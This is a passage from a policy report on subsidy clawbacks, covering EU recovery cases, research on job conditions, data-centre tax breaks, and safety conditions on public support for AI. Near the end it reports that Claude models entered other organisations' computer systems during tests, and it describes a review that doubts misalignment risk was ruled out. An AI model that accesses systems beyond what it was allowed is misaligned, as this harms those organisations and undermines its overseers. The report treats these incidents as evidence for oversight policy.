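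The Commission replied that its own audits had checked compliance with the five-year rule and that it had followed up some breaches. It agreed to ensure that authorities recovered money consistently when a company broke the rule. But it refused to monitor targets that went beyond the rule, which include most promises about jobs. It also defended leniency, arguing that recovering money from a company weakened by a recession could have "severe and counterproductive consequences". Although the Commission was further from the factories than Governor Perry's office, it defended leniency in much the same way as his office had defended the Texas amendments.

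### Nokia's closure in Bochum

In January 2008 the Finnish phone maker Nokia announced that it would close its factory in Bochum, in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia, and move production to Romania, cutting at least 2,300 jobs. IISD's *Nokia and North Rhine-Westphalia spar over investment subsidies* reports that workers at Bochum earned about €29 an hour, much more than workers in Romania.

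Nokia had received subsidies for its Bochum site in 1998 and 1999. The state asked for €41 million back because the company had not kept enough staff there, and Nokia refused (DW, *Subsidy Fraud?* (2008)). On 11 March Nokia received a formal demand for about €60 million, which presumably included interest. The company let the deadline pass while it kept negotiating with the state (Stettes, *Social plan for redundant workers agreed at Nokia plant in Bochum* (2008)).

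They settled in July. Nokia agreed to pay €20 million into the "Growth for Bochum" programme, along with the proceeds from selling the factory and its land. The state's bank would contribute another €20 million, according to BetaNews' *After dumping German plant, Nokia to pitch in on 'Growth for Bochum'* (2008). Later that month, DW reported that Nokia would also reimburse just over €1.3 million, plus interest.

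Leaving aside the sale proceeds and that interest, Nokia agreed to pay

€20 million + €1.3 million = €21.3 million

This was 36 percent of the formal demand, or 52 percent of the €41 million the state had first asked for. Most of the money went to a local fund, which let the state announce help for Bochum without either side conceding the argument about staffing. About half of the cash first announced for the fund was public money.

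Nokia was the world's largest mobile phone maker, so insolvency can't explain the discount. The company disputed the claim, and a court case might have taken years. The state also had little other leverage, since it had paid the subsidy about nine years earlier and Nokia was leaving. A five-year rule would not have helped, because it would have expired before the closure. Still, the state got an agreement within six months of the announcement, far sooner than the Commission and Greece could resolve their dispute over a shipyard.

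### Hellenic Shipyards: the conditions Greece and the yard broke

Hellenic Shipyards, west of Athens, built and repaired naval ships and did work for commercial customers. From 1985 it belonged to ETVA, a state-owned bank. *Commission Decision of 2 July 2008 on the measures C 16/04* (2009) describes how the European Commission handled the yard's subsidies, including how it backed down in the 1990s.

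In December 1992 the Commission let Greece write off some of the yard's debts because the government had promised to privatise its public shipyards by the end of March 1993. Greece missed the deadline. The Commission opened a misuse case a year later, and in July 1995 it decided against the aid. Greece then said a sale was imminent, so the Commission held back formal notice of its decision. Greece sold 49 percent of the shares to the yard's employees and kept the rest, citing defence reasons. In October 1995 the Commission revoked its decision.

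The yard's debts kept growing, and nobody carried out the restructuring. In 1997 the Commission approved a €160 million debt write-off with two new conditions: the yard had to carry out an investment programme to replace its outdated equipment, and the employees had to pay €24 million for their shares over 12 years. In 2002 the Commission approved another €29.5 million to help the yard reduce its capacity, on condition that it limited ship repair to 420,000 hours of work a year.

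According to the Commission's explanation, reprinted by EUbusiness, none of these conditions was met. The yard completed only part of the investment programme, and late. After 2002 it expanded its repair business beyond the limit. Greece broke the condition on the shares by giving them to the employees for free. That breach differs from most of the American ones because the government that broke the condition was also responsible for supervising the deal.

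A competitor did much to uncover these breaches. Greece had not sent the European Commission the required annual reports, but Elefsis, a rival Greek shipyard, began complaining in 2002 and had sent 31 letters by June 2006. The Commission opened an investigation in 2004 and extended it in 2006 as it discovered more measures.

In July 2008 it ordered Greece to recover more than €230 million, within four months. About four-fifths of this was misused aid:

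€160 million + €29.5 million = €189.5 million

The rest was mainly the benefit of loans, guarantees and share purchases that Greece had never notified.

The Commission also found that when two German companies, HDW and Ferrostaal, bought the yard in 2002, ETVA promised to compensate them for any aid the yard had to repay. One part of the Greek state would have collected the money while another part paid it back to the buyers. The Commission banned this guarantee because it would have cancelled the effect of any recovery.

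### Ten years of trying to collect

Greece argued that full recovery could bankrupt the yard and leave its navy without a supplier. EU law lets governments support military production for security reasons, and the Commission assumed that three-quarters of any general support for the yard had gone to its military work. It therefore told Greece to recover the aid only from the yard's commercial side. The Commission reasoned that using money meant for the navy to pay off the commercial side's debt would amount to a new subsidy.

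In December 2010 the Commission accepted a compromise. By then the amount at stake had reached €539 million, according to Agence Europe's *Greek commitments on Hellenic Shipyards accepted* (2010). Neos Kosmos reported that the yard would sell its non-naval assets to repay part of the aid and stay out of commercial work for 15 years to make up for the rest. The exchange was sensible in principle, since a company that leaves the commercial market can no longer use its subsidies against commercial rivals. But Greece had to prove that the parties were keeping their commitments, and the dispute continued.

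The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-93/17 Commission v Greece* (2018) describes what followed. In June 2012 the Court found that Greece had failed to carry out the 2008 decision. The yard also challenged that decision, and the Court dismissed its final appeal in February 2013. In 2014 Greece passed a law that suspended all enforcement against the yard's assets, again for reasons of national security. A government that relied on an AI developer for defence work could be tempted to do the same.

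Greece did not send the yard a recovery order until December 2015, more than seven years after the Commission's decision. It demanded €523 million, and in June 2017 it asked for a further €95 million. Interest probably explains most of the increase from the original €230 million. When officials tried to seize the yard's commercial assets in February 2017, they recovered nothing, because other creditors had already obtained court orders and the yard was in financial trouble.

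In November 2018 the Court fined Greece €10 million, plus €7.294 million for every six months of further delay. It considered the length of the delay and Greece's record of similar failures, but also took into account that the Greek economy had shrunk by more than a quarter between 2010 and 2016.

The Greek Ministry of Finance described the position in a reply to members of parliament in September 2021. The yard had been in special administration, a form of insolvency, since March 2018, and the administrator had already sold its commercial assets. The best offers for what remained came to €26 million, about 4 percent of the €618 million that Greece had demanded. Five half-years had passed since the judgment by then, so the fines had reached

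€10 million + 5 × €7.294 million = €46.5 million

Greece had paid €24.6 million of this. The fines were thus already larger than the offers for the rest of the yard.

The ministry also explained that when a company can't repay the aid, the state must register its claim in the insolvency proceedings. If the state can't collect the full amount, the company has to be wound up and leave the market permanently. A buyer of its assets may also owe the aid if it is the same business under a new name. One important sign that the buyer is a separate business is that the sale doesn't require it to take on the existing workers' contracts. Keeping the workforce could therefore help make a buyer liable for the old debt, which is hard to reconcile with the usual purpose of an industrial subsidy.

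In April 2023 the shipowner George Prokopiou signed a deal to take over the yard, and inforMARE (2023) reported that he planned to modernise it. In a later parliamentary question, the Greek party PASOK said that many of the former workers had still not received all the money courts had found they were owed, 13 years after the yard stopped paying wages in April 2012.

### Can a government still forgive the debt?

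Without the Commission, Greece would probably never have asked for the money. It had given away the employees' shares and promised to compensate the yard's buyers, and it later blocked seizures by law. The Commission made it impossible for Greece to cancel the debt openly, but Greece could still delay. While it did, the yard ran out of money and other creditors got ahead of Greece.

The formula for a company's expected loss from a breach shows why this matters. In the earlier example, a company that had received all of its $100 million subsidy faced an expected loss of $16 million. An outside enforcer might raise the chance that the government demands repayment from 50 percent to 100 percent. Suppose, however, that a decade of litigation reduced the share it could collect from 40 percent to 10 percent. Ignoring interest, the expected loss would be

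0.8 × 1 × 0.1 × $100 million = $8 million

These numbers are invented, but they show that a certain demand can deter less than an uncertain one if it comes too late.

The fines were also too small and too slow to change the Greek government's incentives much. The annual fines came to about €14.6 million, or 2.4 percent of the sum the government was supposed to recover. The lump sum came to less than €1.7 million for each of the six years since the 2012 judgment. A government that believed its navy needed the yard could reasonably decide to pay the fines. Larger fines might have worked better, but they would have punished Greek taxpayers during a depression for aid that a company had received.

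The Court fined Greece again in January 2022, this time for failing to recover aid from the mining company Larco. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-51/20 Commission v Greece* (2022) imposed a lump sum of €5.5 million, plus more than €4 million for every six months of delay. Greece is an extreme example, and other member states may comply more readily.

The Commission had much less trouble with a €22.9 million investment grant to the shipyard, which it had also approved in 1997 and Greece had still not paid when the investigation began. The Commission allowed the grant to cover spending up to the end of 2001, partly because an earthquake in 1999 had delayed the work, and prohibited any payment for later spending. Because the grant was still unpaid, the Commission could enforce this deadline without Greece having to recover money from the yard.

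## Do clawback clauses change what companies do?

The Commission saved public money when it stopped Greece from paying the shipyard's expired grant, but the yard had still not modernised as promised. Clawbacks are also meant to deter companies from breaking their promises, but economists have tested this effect much less often than the effects of subsidies.

### What would show that a clawback works?

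A state may rarely claw back money because companies keep their promises, because targets are so low that nobody misses them, or because officials never ask for repayment. Near-universal compliance is the least likely explanation. *When do firms deliver on the jobs they promise* (Raghunandan and two co-authors, 2023) found that 63 percent of state subsidies awarded to listed US companies between 2004 and 2015 met their job targets. The true rate is probably lower, according to a summary by the same researchers (Duke University, *When Do Firms Deliver on the Jobs They Promise*, 2022), because they could study only subsidies whose results were available.

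High compliance would not prove that clawbacks work either. Profitable and fast-growing companies met their targets more often, and heavily indebted ones less often. Companies that had donated to state campaigns and received their subsidy in a re-election year were about 14 to 16 percentage points less likely to meet them. Companies that met their targets also won more subsidies later, especially in the same state. The hope of another subsidy may motivate companies even without a clawback, though strong companies may just be better at both hiring and winning subsidies.

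A proper test would give similar companies the same subsidy and target, but put a clawback in only some of the contracts, ideally chosen at random. Suppose the average company would create 400 jobs with no subsidy, 430 with a subsidy, and 450 with a subsidy and a clawback (the numbers are invented), so that the clawback adds 20 jobs. If the target were 400 and every company behaved like the average one, all of them would comply with or without the clause. The state would have no clawbacks to record, so its records would not show the clause's effect. The test would also have to count companies that did not apply because of the clause.

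Nobody seems to have tested this on industrial subsidies. The closest comparison is research on car dealers by Lamar Pierce, Alex Rees-Jones and Charlotte Blank, described in the John Locke Foundation's *Clawback contracts are costly* (2020). Dealers on clawback-type contracts sold 5 percent fewer vehicles than dealers on financially identical contracts without a clawback. Selling cars is very different from building a factory, but the result is a reason not to assume that people work harder to keep money than to earn it.

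### Hiring credits with and without clawbacks

The best direct evidence on subsidies comes from Neumark and Grijalva (2015), in *The Employment Effects of State Hiring Credits*. They built a database of 147 state tax credits for companies that add or keep jobs, of which 54 let the state recapture money. They then compared monthly employment in states that introduced a credit with employment in states that did not. In simplified form, they estimated

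Δln(Eₛₜ) = Σ βₖ ΔHCₛ,ₜ₋ₖ + controls, for k = 0 to 12

E is employment in state s in month t. HC is 1 if the state has a certain type of credit and 0 otherwise, and βₖ is the change in employment growth k months after the credit starts. The sum of the β's is the effect on employment after a year. The controls include the minimum wage, the governor's party and a forecast of each state's employment based on its mix of industries.

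The table shows the estimated change in total state employment after a year, with standard errors in brackets. An estimate smaller than about twice its standard error could easily be due to chance.

| Period | Credits with a clawback | Credits without one |
|---|---|---|
| 1991–2011 | +0.28% (0.21) | +0.13% (0.17) |
| 1995–2011 | +0.42% (0.30) | +0.01% (0.19) |
| 2007–2011 | +0.82% (0.42) | −0.49% (0.34) |

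The gap between the two columns matters most for judging clawbacks. In 2007–2011, around the Great Recession, it was 1.31 percentage points. If the two estimates are independent, which is only an approximation, the standard error of the gap is

√(0.42² + 0.34²) = 0.54

A gap that large would rarely arise by chance. But in 1995–2011 the gap was only 0.41 points, with a standard error of about 0.36.

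The recession result is also fragile because it rests on only four cases in which a state gained or lost a credit with a clawback. Unrelated job growth in one or two states could have produced it. Neumark and Grijalva calculated 96 estimates for this period, and some were bound to look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the only clawback estimate that remained significant was the effect after four months, and only under the more lenient of two corrections. When they counted how many credits a state had, instead of whether it had any, the positive effect for 1995–2011 disappeared. An effect of 0.82 percent also seems large for a tax credit, since it would mean about 25,000 more jobs in a state with 3 million.

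Even a solid gap would not show that the clawback caused it, because states that write clawbacks may also design their credits better in other ways. But Neumark and Grijalva had good reasons to expect an effect, since a clawback can make companies meet their goals or keep companies that can't meet them from applying.

Neumark and Grijalva also checked whether companies were adding jobs. A company can collect a credit for hiring one worker while letting another go, which economists call churning. In quarterly data for 2007–2011, credits with clawbacks raised employment by about 1.1 percent after a year but raised hiring by about 12 percent, which Neumark and Grijalva interpret as a sign of considerable churning. The two percentages can't be compared directly, because the people hired in a quarter are only a fraction of all employees, and companies must also replace people who leave. Still,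 the gap suggests that clawbacks did not stop companies from collecting credits for hiring that added no jobs.

They cite earlier research suggesting that about ten subsidised hires produce one additional job. At $3,000 to $4,000 a hire, each additional job would cost $30,000 to $40,000. They argue that this could still be cheaper than creating jobs through the 2009 federal stimulus.

### Did compliant companies grow faster?

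Jensen (2017), in *The effect of economic development incentives and clawback provisions on job creation*, matched subsidised companies in the main incentive programmes of Maryland and Virginia with similar companies outside the programmes. He found that the subsidies had essentially no effect on job creation. He recorded his methods before receiving the data, so he could not choose an analysis to suit the results.

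He then left out the companies that had faced clawbacks for breaking their agreements. If a few failures had been hiding the success of the other companies, the result should have improved. It did not, even though the test favours the subsidies by removing known failures from the subsidised group but not similar failures from the comparison group.

The result suggests that companies that kept their promises grew about as much as similar companies that had promised nothing. The states therefore seem to have gained few jobs from the companies that kept their promises, though the clawbacks may have recovered money from those that fell short. The result does not measure the effect of the clawback clause itself, which would require comparing the same subsidy with and without it.

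### Promises companies would have kept anyway

This is probably because many subsidised companies would have invested in the same place without the money. Tim Bartik, an economist at the Upjohn Institute, reviewed 30 studies of incentives in 2018, as the Better Cities Project notes. He estimated that a typical incentive changes the decisions of 2 to 25 percent of the companies that receive it.

Studies of single programmes give similar answers. *Job creation and firm-specific location incentives* (Jensen 2016) found that a Kansas programme had no discernible effect on employment. Companies there strongly recommended the programme to others, but few had hired more people because of it. About 20 percent would have hired fewer workers without the incentive, according to JLARC's *Findings of peer-reviewed research*, a review for the Virginia legislature. Jensen's study of Chapter 313, a Texas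 programme, found that only 15 percent of participating companies would otherwise have invested in another state, according to Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*.

The pattern also holds nationally. *Striking a Balance* (Donegan, Lester and Lowe, 2018) matched business records to 2,604 subsidy deals, each with a promise to create or keep at least 100 jobs. The subsidised sites created no more jobs than similar sites without subsidies, although smaller sites did better than very large ones.

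An example shows why a clawback cannot fix this. Suppose a state gives $1 million to each of 100 companies, and each creates the 100 jobs it promised. The state has apparently paid $10,000 a job. If the subsidy changed the decisions of only 15 companies, it caused 1,500 jobs, and the true cost is

$100 million / 1,500 = $66,667 a job

At the ends of Bartik's range, the cost would be $40,000 or $500,000. Officials could check every payroll and still have nothing to claw back, because every company met its target. A condition can be enforced and still achieve nothing if the company meets it by doing what it had already planned. A safety condition on an AI developer would have the same weakness if it required only tests that the developer already ran.

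Some studies are more favourable to subsidies. Chirinko and Wilson found that state job creation credits increase employment at a cost of about $18,000 a job, although the full effect takes several years. They allowed for companies that postpone hiring until a credit takes effect, because this delay can inflate the estimated benefit by as much as 34 percent.

There is also European evidence that large subsidies change behaviour. *Spillover, Efficiency and Equity Effects of Regional Firm Subsidies* (Siegloch, Wehrhöfer and Etzel, 2022) studied a scheme that paid up to half the investment costs of manufacturers in East Germany. When the subsidy rate fell by one percentage point, manufacturing employment fell by 1 percent. The study tested the effect of the subsidy's size, not of the conditions attached to it.

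A clawback can be worthwhile even if it doesn't change what companies do, because it limits the government's loss when a project fails. The Upjohn Institute's *New study*, which summarises research on 50 clean-energy projects, concludes that governments can greatly reduce their losses on cancelled projects by recovering much of the money they paid up front.

### California's audited tax credit

California tries to avoid paying for jobs that companies would create anyway. Its California Competes Tax Credit allocated more than $1.5 billion between 2014 and 2021. Each company says how much credit it wants and how much it will spend on new staff and investment. Officials then calculate

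score = credit requested / (promised pay + promised investment)

A company that requests $2 million and promises to spend $40 million scores 0.05. Officials shortlist the companies with the lowest scores until the requests add up to twice the available budget. They then examine these companies, preferring those that seem unlikely to expand without the credit. Some companies skip the first stage, for example if their chief executive certifies that the project would otherwise go to another state.

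The cutoff depends on the other applications, so no company can know it in advance. Companies just below it should therefore resemble those just above it, which makes the two groups a good comparison. In *Firm Responses to Hiring and Investment Subsidies*, Hyman, Freedman and colleagues (2024) found that companies below the cutoff increased their employment in California by 11 to 32 percent more within three years than those above it. They found little evidence that these companies cut jobs in other states to do so.

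The credit's conditions are strict. Contracts set yearly milestones for five years, and a company that misses one cannot claim that year's credit unless it catches up later. The state can also recover credits if the company does not keep the new jobs for another three years. The state's tax board audits the companies. Hyman and colleagues estimate that the state recaptured 37 percent of the credits offered, although the most common outcome for a company was no recapture.

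This is the strongest evidence that a subsidy with enforced conditions can create jobs, but it does not show how much the clawback contributed, because California also chose companies carefully, required investment alongside hiring and withheld credits until companies reached their milestones. Hyman and colleagues point out that companies may set cautious milestones because a narrow miss costs them the whole year's credit. Lower milestones would improve compliance without creating extra jobs.

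### Do clawbacks drive investors away?

Companies that receive subsidies, and their advisers, are among the main critics of clawbacks. Smathers (2019) explains in a law journal article, *Outfoxed or Conning Ourselves*, that advisers tell companies to avoid clawbacks or, failing that, to soften them. A state that insists on a clawback may then face pressure to offer a larger subsidy to compete with other states. Area Development (2017) warned businesses about poorly negotiated clawbacks but noted that officials increasingly needed to include them.

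The effect on the size of the subsidy is easy to work out in a simple case. Suppose a company would accept $10 million with no clawback, and thinks it has a 10 percent chance of having to repay everything. To be equally well off on average, it needs

$10 million / 0.9 = $11.1 million

If the state agrees about the risk and can collect the full debt, its expected cost is still $10 million, because it gets the money back 10 percent of the time. A company that privately puts its chance of failure at 60 percent would need $25 million. The clause therefore most deters companies that doubt their own promises, and the state may be better off without them.

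The calculation doesn't account for how much risk a company can bear. A young company that is likely to succeed but has little cash might still reject a clawback, because repaying the subsidy in a bad year could bankrupt it. The state could lose some good projects, especially if a neighbouring state offered similar money without the clause.

There is little direct evidence on how many investors leave, but what exists does not suggest that many do. California received about 3,800 applications over roughly four years despite its audits and clawbacks, though nobody knows how many it would have received with easier terms. Jensen found that most Chapter 313 companies would not have invested in another state even without an incentive, which also makes it unlikely that many would leave. The objection is more serious for the minority whose decisions depend on the subsidy, because the state most needs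 to attract those companies.

Losing some applicants could also be a benefit. McCombs School of Business' *Tax Giveaways Create More Jobs When Someone’s Watching* describes a study by Lisa De Simone and colleagues of laws that require governments to disclose their subsidies. Laws requiring disclosure within government seemed to improve job creation, but laws requiring public disclosure had little effect, partly because governments published outdated information or switched to subsidies the laws did not cover. The article suggests that better monitoring might deter marginal companies from making empty promises.

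## What conditions has public support for AI carried so far?

The California tax credit that Hyman and colleagues studied is now open to AI companies on the same terms as any other business. Most public support for AI has come with similar conditions on jobs and investment, or with hardly any. A few governments have asked for more, such as protecting models from theft. But no government appears to have withheld or recovered support because an AI developer broke a safety condition, so nobody knows how well governments would enforce one.

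### California's credits for AI companies

On 2 December 2026 a five-member California state committee met to consider tax credits worth $301 million for 12 companies. The agenda from the governor's business office, *California Competes Committee Meeting* (GO-Biz, 2026), includes two AI companies. Nscale would receive $35 million for adding 693 jobs and investing $114 million in San Francisco. Nscale builds data centres and has a multibillion-dollar deal with the AI developer Anthropic, according to *Data center builder Nscale files for IPO after multibillion-dollar Anthropic deal* (Deutscher, 2026). Lila Sciences, which runs automated AI laboratories, would receive $15.5 million for adding 307 jobs and investing $153 million. Each credit comes to about $50,500 a job, compared with an average of $31,500 for all 12 proposals.

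Neither Nscale nor Lila seems to have received its credit at that meeting. The governor announced only ten awards the next day, and a copy of the announcement, Newsroom America's *Newsom Announces CalCompetes Tax Credits Backing $1.4 Billion in Investment* (2026), mentions neither company. The announced totals also fit the agenda with the two companies left out.

| | Jobs | Investment |
|---|---|---|
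| All 12 proposals | 9,562 | $1,674 million |
| Without Nscale and Lila | 8,562 | $1,408 million |
| Governor's announcement | more than 8,500 | more than $1,400 million |

The committee may have rejected or postponed the two proposals, or the companies may have withdrawn them.

The most disputed award went to Anduril, which makes autonomous aircraft, submarines and surveillance towers. The committee approved its $50 million credit by three votes to two. *California awards $50 million tax break to Thiel-linked surveillance and military firm* (Pho, 2026) describes the debate before the vote as a forum on war, immigration and machines that kill people. But the commitments reported in Focal News' *California Grants $50M Tax Credit to Anduril Despite Heated Debate* (2026) were to add nearly 4,000 staff by 2030, with average pay of about $154,000. If the agreement has no other conditions, Anduril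 could keep the credit whatever its weapons did, and members who objected to the weapons would have no breach to act on after the vote.

The same agenda shows that "recapture" in California often doesn't mean getting money back. Officials proposed to recapture $58.2 million of earlier credits. At least $46.8 million of that, or 80 percent, came from six companies that had dropped their plans and asked to end their agreements. Another $6 million was credit that Fujifilm Irvine Scientific had not earned when its agreement expired. The agenda lists the recapture of a $1.7 million credit from AgLand Renewables, a biogas company, as a case of material breach.

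Most of these recaptures therefore seem to be cancellations of credits that companies had never used, which the state could then offer to others. Hyman and colleagues estimate that California recaptured 37 percent of the credits it offered, but much of that may be money the state never gave up. California's conditions still worked, since companies that did not expand did not get the credit. However, the figure is little evidence of the state's ability to collect a debt from a company that has already benefited.

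### Tax breaks for data centres

States give far more to AI through tax breaks for data centres, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models. These tax breaks usually exempt the owner from sales tax on building materials, servers and other equipment. *Cloudy With a Loss of Spending Control*, a Good Jobs First report (LeRoy and Tarczynska, 2025), calls the exemptions "virtually automatic". Most states wrote their hiring and investment requirements when data centres were much smaller, so almost any new one qualifies. No state limits how much a single company can save. The exemptions usually last for decades, and in six states they never expire.

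These exemptions are worth a lot because servers need replacing every two to five years. Suppose a company buys $1 billion of servers every four years for 20 years, in a place with a 6 percent sales tax. It makes five purchases and saves

5 × 0.06 × $1 billion = $300 million

The company receives the benefit of the exemption in stages, much like a grant paid in instalments, even though the state never pays the money out. After the first purchase, the company still has $240 million of savings to lose, so a state that could suspend the exemption would keep considerable leverage for most of the 20 years.

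Illinois's exemption lasts 20 years, but companies must renew their certificates every five, according to the Illinois Department of Commerce and Economic Opportunity. Officials could check a company's record before each renewal. The state paused the whole programme from 1 July 2026 as a change of policy, not as a penalty for anything a company had done.

Automatic exemptions are also hard to budget for. Texas expected its exemptions to cost $130 million in the 2025 financial year, but 23 months later it raised the estimate to $1 billion, as LeRoy and Tarczynska point out. Georgia raised its estimate for 2026 by 664 percent, to $2.5 billion, according to AutoInformed. Some data centres in Georgia had not filed their annual reports, so the state's cost projections for certain years relied on estimates of construction spending. If a state doesn't know how much a company has saved, it will struggle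 to work out how much to recover.

A single project can receive billions of dollars in public support. An analysis by Sherwood News, cited in Fortune (2026), estimated the tax breaks at $3.3 billion for Hyperion, a $10 billion data centre that Meta is building in Louisiana.

Outsiders can rarely tell what the public gets in return for data-centre subsidies. At least 36 states have subsidies specifically for data centres, but only 11 name the companies that benefit, according to Stateline's *Most states don’t disclose which companies get data center incentives, report finds* (2025). Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, gives up nearly $1 billion a year without naming the recipients. Companies often negotiate under code names or through subsidiaries, and ask officials to sign non-disclosure agreements. Good Jobs First (2025) found no state that published both the number of jobs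 it expected and the number that companies created.

Disclosure can get worse as costs rise. Illinois went from 6 projects with an exemption in 2020 to 27 by 2024, while the state stopped including a yearly figure for lost revenue in its annual report in the 2023 financial year (Fortune, September 2026).

*Cloudy Data, Costly Deals*, a report by Good Jobs First, says the few states that have calculated their returns found that they lose between 52 and 70 cents of every dollar they give up. Good Jobs First wants states to abolish the exemptions and writes its reports to make that case. Local governments may do better than the states because they collect property tax on the buildings, as Mount Pleasant expects to do from Microsoft. None of these calculations concerns safety, and the job conditions are so easy to meet that enforcing them strictly would change little.

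A safety condition on a data centre would also have to bind the company that develops the models. Meta builds data centres for its own models, so a state could impose the condition on Meta directly. Nscale mainly supplies computing power to other companies. If California required Nscale to test models for dangerous abilities, Nscale would have to write that duty into its contracts with customers such as Anthropic, and if a customer ignored it, the state could penalise only Nscale.

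### Federal land in return for security and testing

The United States came closest to a true safety condition in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. Executive Order 14141 directed the Departments of Defense and Energy to find federal land that companies could lease for very large AI data centres. Developers would pay for the land and construction, while the government would provide the sites and help with permits and grid connections.

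In return, developers had to bring enough new clean power to match what the data centre used, and meet high labour standards. They also had to follow security standards that protected the site and the weights of the models there. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who steals them can run the model. Developers also had to work with the government's AI Safety Institute so that it could evaluate whether their models posed national security risks.

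An executive order instructs officials, so these conditions would have bound a company only once they were written into its lease. The obvious penalty for a breach would have been to end the lease. But by the time of a breach, a developer might have spent billions of dollars on a building it could not move, and the government might have wanted the computing power for itself. Officials would have faced the same difficulty as a state with a half-finished factory. A smaller penalty, such as a fine or a temporary shutdown, might have been more credible.

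No developer reached that stage. The order set deadlines of 30 June 2025 for choosing developers and January 2026 for starting construction. The Energy Department, by then under President Trump, identified 16 possible sites in April and asked companies for their views. Trump revoked the order on 23 July, before anyone had signed a lease under it. The next day the department picked four sites for development, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina.

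The land offer survived, but the order that required the safety terms was revoked. Its replacement, Executive Order 14318, focused on faster permits and offered loans, grants and tax incentives to large data-centre projects. It did not require developers to secure or test their models. Officials could still put security terms in individual leases, but they no longer had to require the tests.

The president could cancel the conditions in Order 14141 alone, because no company was bound by them and no statute required them. Removing the milestones from Intel's chip subsidy was harder because it needed Intel's consent. The cancellation of the order's conditions is evidence of how long an executive order lasts after a change of government, but not of whether developers would have complied.

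### South Korea's contest for home-grown models

South Korea has threatened to withdraw support from AI developers, though to enforce a condition on originality rather than safety. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage and NC AI, to build large Korean AI models. The government offered them advanced chips, data and help with hiring, and planned to review them about every six months, cutting the field until two remained.

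The first review, in January 2026, scored each team out of 100, with 40 points for benchmark tests, 35 for expert judgments and 25 for user ratings. The teams also had to show that they had built their own models rather than adapting foreign ones. The ministry had intended to remove one team but removed two.

NC AI was eliminated because it had the lowest score. Naver Cloud scored well enough to stay, but the ministry disqualified it for breaking the originality condition. Its model interpreted images using a ready-made component from Qwen, a family of models by the Chinese company Alibaba. Naver argued that the core of its model was its own and that borrowing a standard component was a reasonable engineering choice. The ministry objected that Naver had used Qwen's learned weights without retraining them.

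Critics complained that the ministry had not defined originality clearly enough at the start. Originality was hard to define because nearly all developers reuse published designs and code. Another contestant, Upstage, had been accused of copying a Chinese model. It responded by showing its training records at a public session, and the accuser later apologised. As with the undefined "full-time" jobs in Texas, the vague wording left the hardest decision, what counted as original, until after the companies had done the work.

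Still, the ministry enforced the condition against one of the country's largest technology companies within six months of choosing the teams. Three things made this easier. The support came in stages, so the ministry only had to stop providing it. Three other teams remained, so removing Naver did not end the project, whereas Wisconsin had no second company to build Foxconn's factory. Because Naver had published its model, outsiders could compare the component's weights with Qwen's and see that they were nearly identical. Outsiders might find no such evidence of poor security or careless testing.

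The ministry then opened an extra place and allowed the two removed teams to apply for it. Both declined, and in February 2026 the place went to a start-up, Motif Technologies. A second chance can be sensible when the rules were unclear, but it also weakens the threat of removal for the remaining teams.

### Support in Europe and Britain

The European Union plans to help pay for AI gigafactories, data centres with around 100,000 advanced chips each. In 2025 the European Commission proposed a €20 billion fund for up to five of them. There seems to be no announced penalty tied specifically to the safety of the models trained there.

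General EU grant rules are a partial substitute for specific AI safety conditions. The EU's standard grant agreement requires recipients to follow ethical principles and any security rules set for the project, and it allows the EU to reduce the grant if they don't. But the duty is broad, so an official would have to show that a particular failure in AI testing breached it. The recipient may also be the company running the AI gigafactory rather than the developer using it.

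The EU relies more on its AI Act, which applies to developers whether or not they receive a subsidy, and continues to apply after any subsidy has been paid in full. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks and to protect the models from theft. The Commission can fine developers that don't comply up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

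Britain has mostly kept its AI safety work separate from its funding for AI companies. In 2025 the government announced a Sovereign AI Unit with up to £500 million to support British AI companies. It also signed memoranda with Anthropic and OpenAI that cover cooperation on AI security, among other things. The memoranda are not legally binding, so the government could not withhold or recover money if either company stopped cooperating.

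Britain's Subsidy Control Act 2022 lets a public body recover a subsidy that a company has misused, meaning spent on something other than its intended purpose. If a developer took £10 million to train a model and spent it on an office, the government could ask for the money back. But if it trained the model as agreed and skipped a safety test, it would still have used the money for its intended purpose. To recover the money in that case, the government would need a term in the funding agreement that required the test and allowed recovery if the developer skipped it.

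## Would a safety condition on AI support bind after payment?

If a British funding agreement did contain that term, a developer who skipped a safety test would owe the money back. To recover it, the government would still have to take the same five steps as Maryland did with Under Armour: get a report, verify it, find a breach, decide to act and collect the money. Officials often struggle with these steps even when the condition concerns jobs, which they can count.

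### Breaches the developer has not noticed

An AI developer can break a safety condition without knowing it, whereas a company that misses a job target can see the shortfall in its payroll. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which the company's Claude models got into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet.

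Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents on 30 July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed some transcripts, and staff found the fourth incident, from January, only in August, while assembling material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other incidents as serious. If a subsidy contract had required a report in July, Anthropic could have answered honestly and still left out a six-month-old breach.

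A legal duty to report has the same limitation. A 2026 Illinois law gives AI developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. The 72 hours start when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*), so a developer that doesn't look for incidents will have fewer to report.

### How far can outsiders confirm a safety claim?

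Wage records can confirm a headcount, but verifying a safety claim takes experts with access to the developer's models and data. Even those experts may not reach a firm answer.

In an August 2026 risk report on its own models, Anthropic argued that there was little risk of a catastrophe caused by misalignment, which means a model pursuing goals its developer did not intend. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought this was probably right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They considered the report far from adequate to rule out misalignment, and doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one.

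The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report, and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither. Like a Texas official reading a company's summary of its jobs, the reviewers depended on the company's own account, although they had far more expertise. Their conclusion would also be a poor basis for a long-term safety condition, because a later model might be capable enough to cause a catastrophe.

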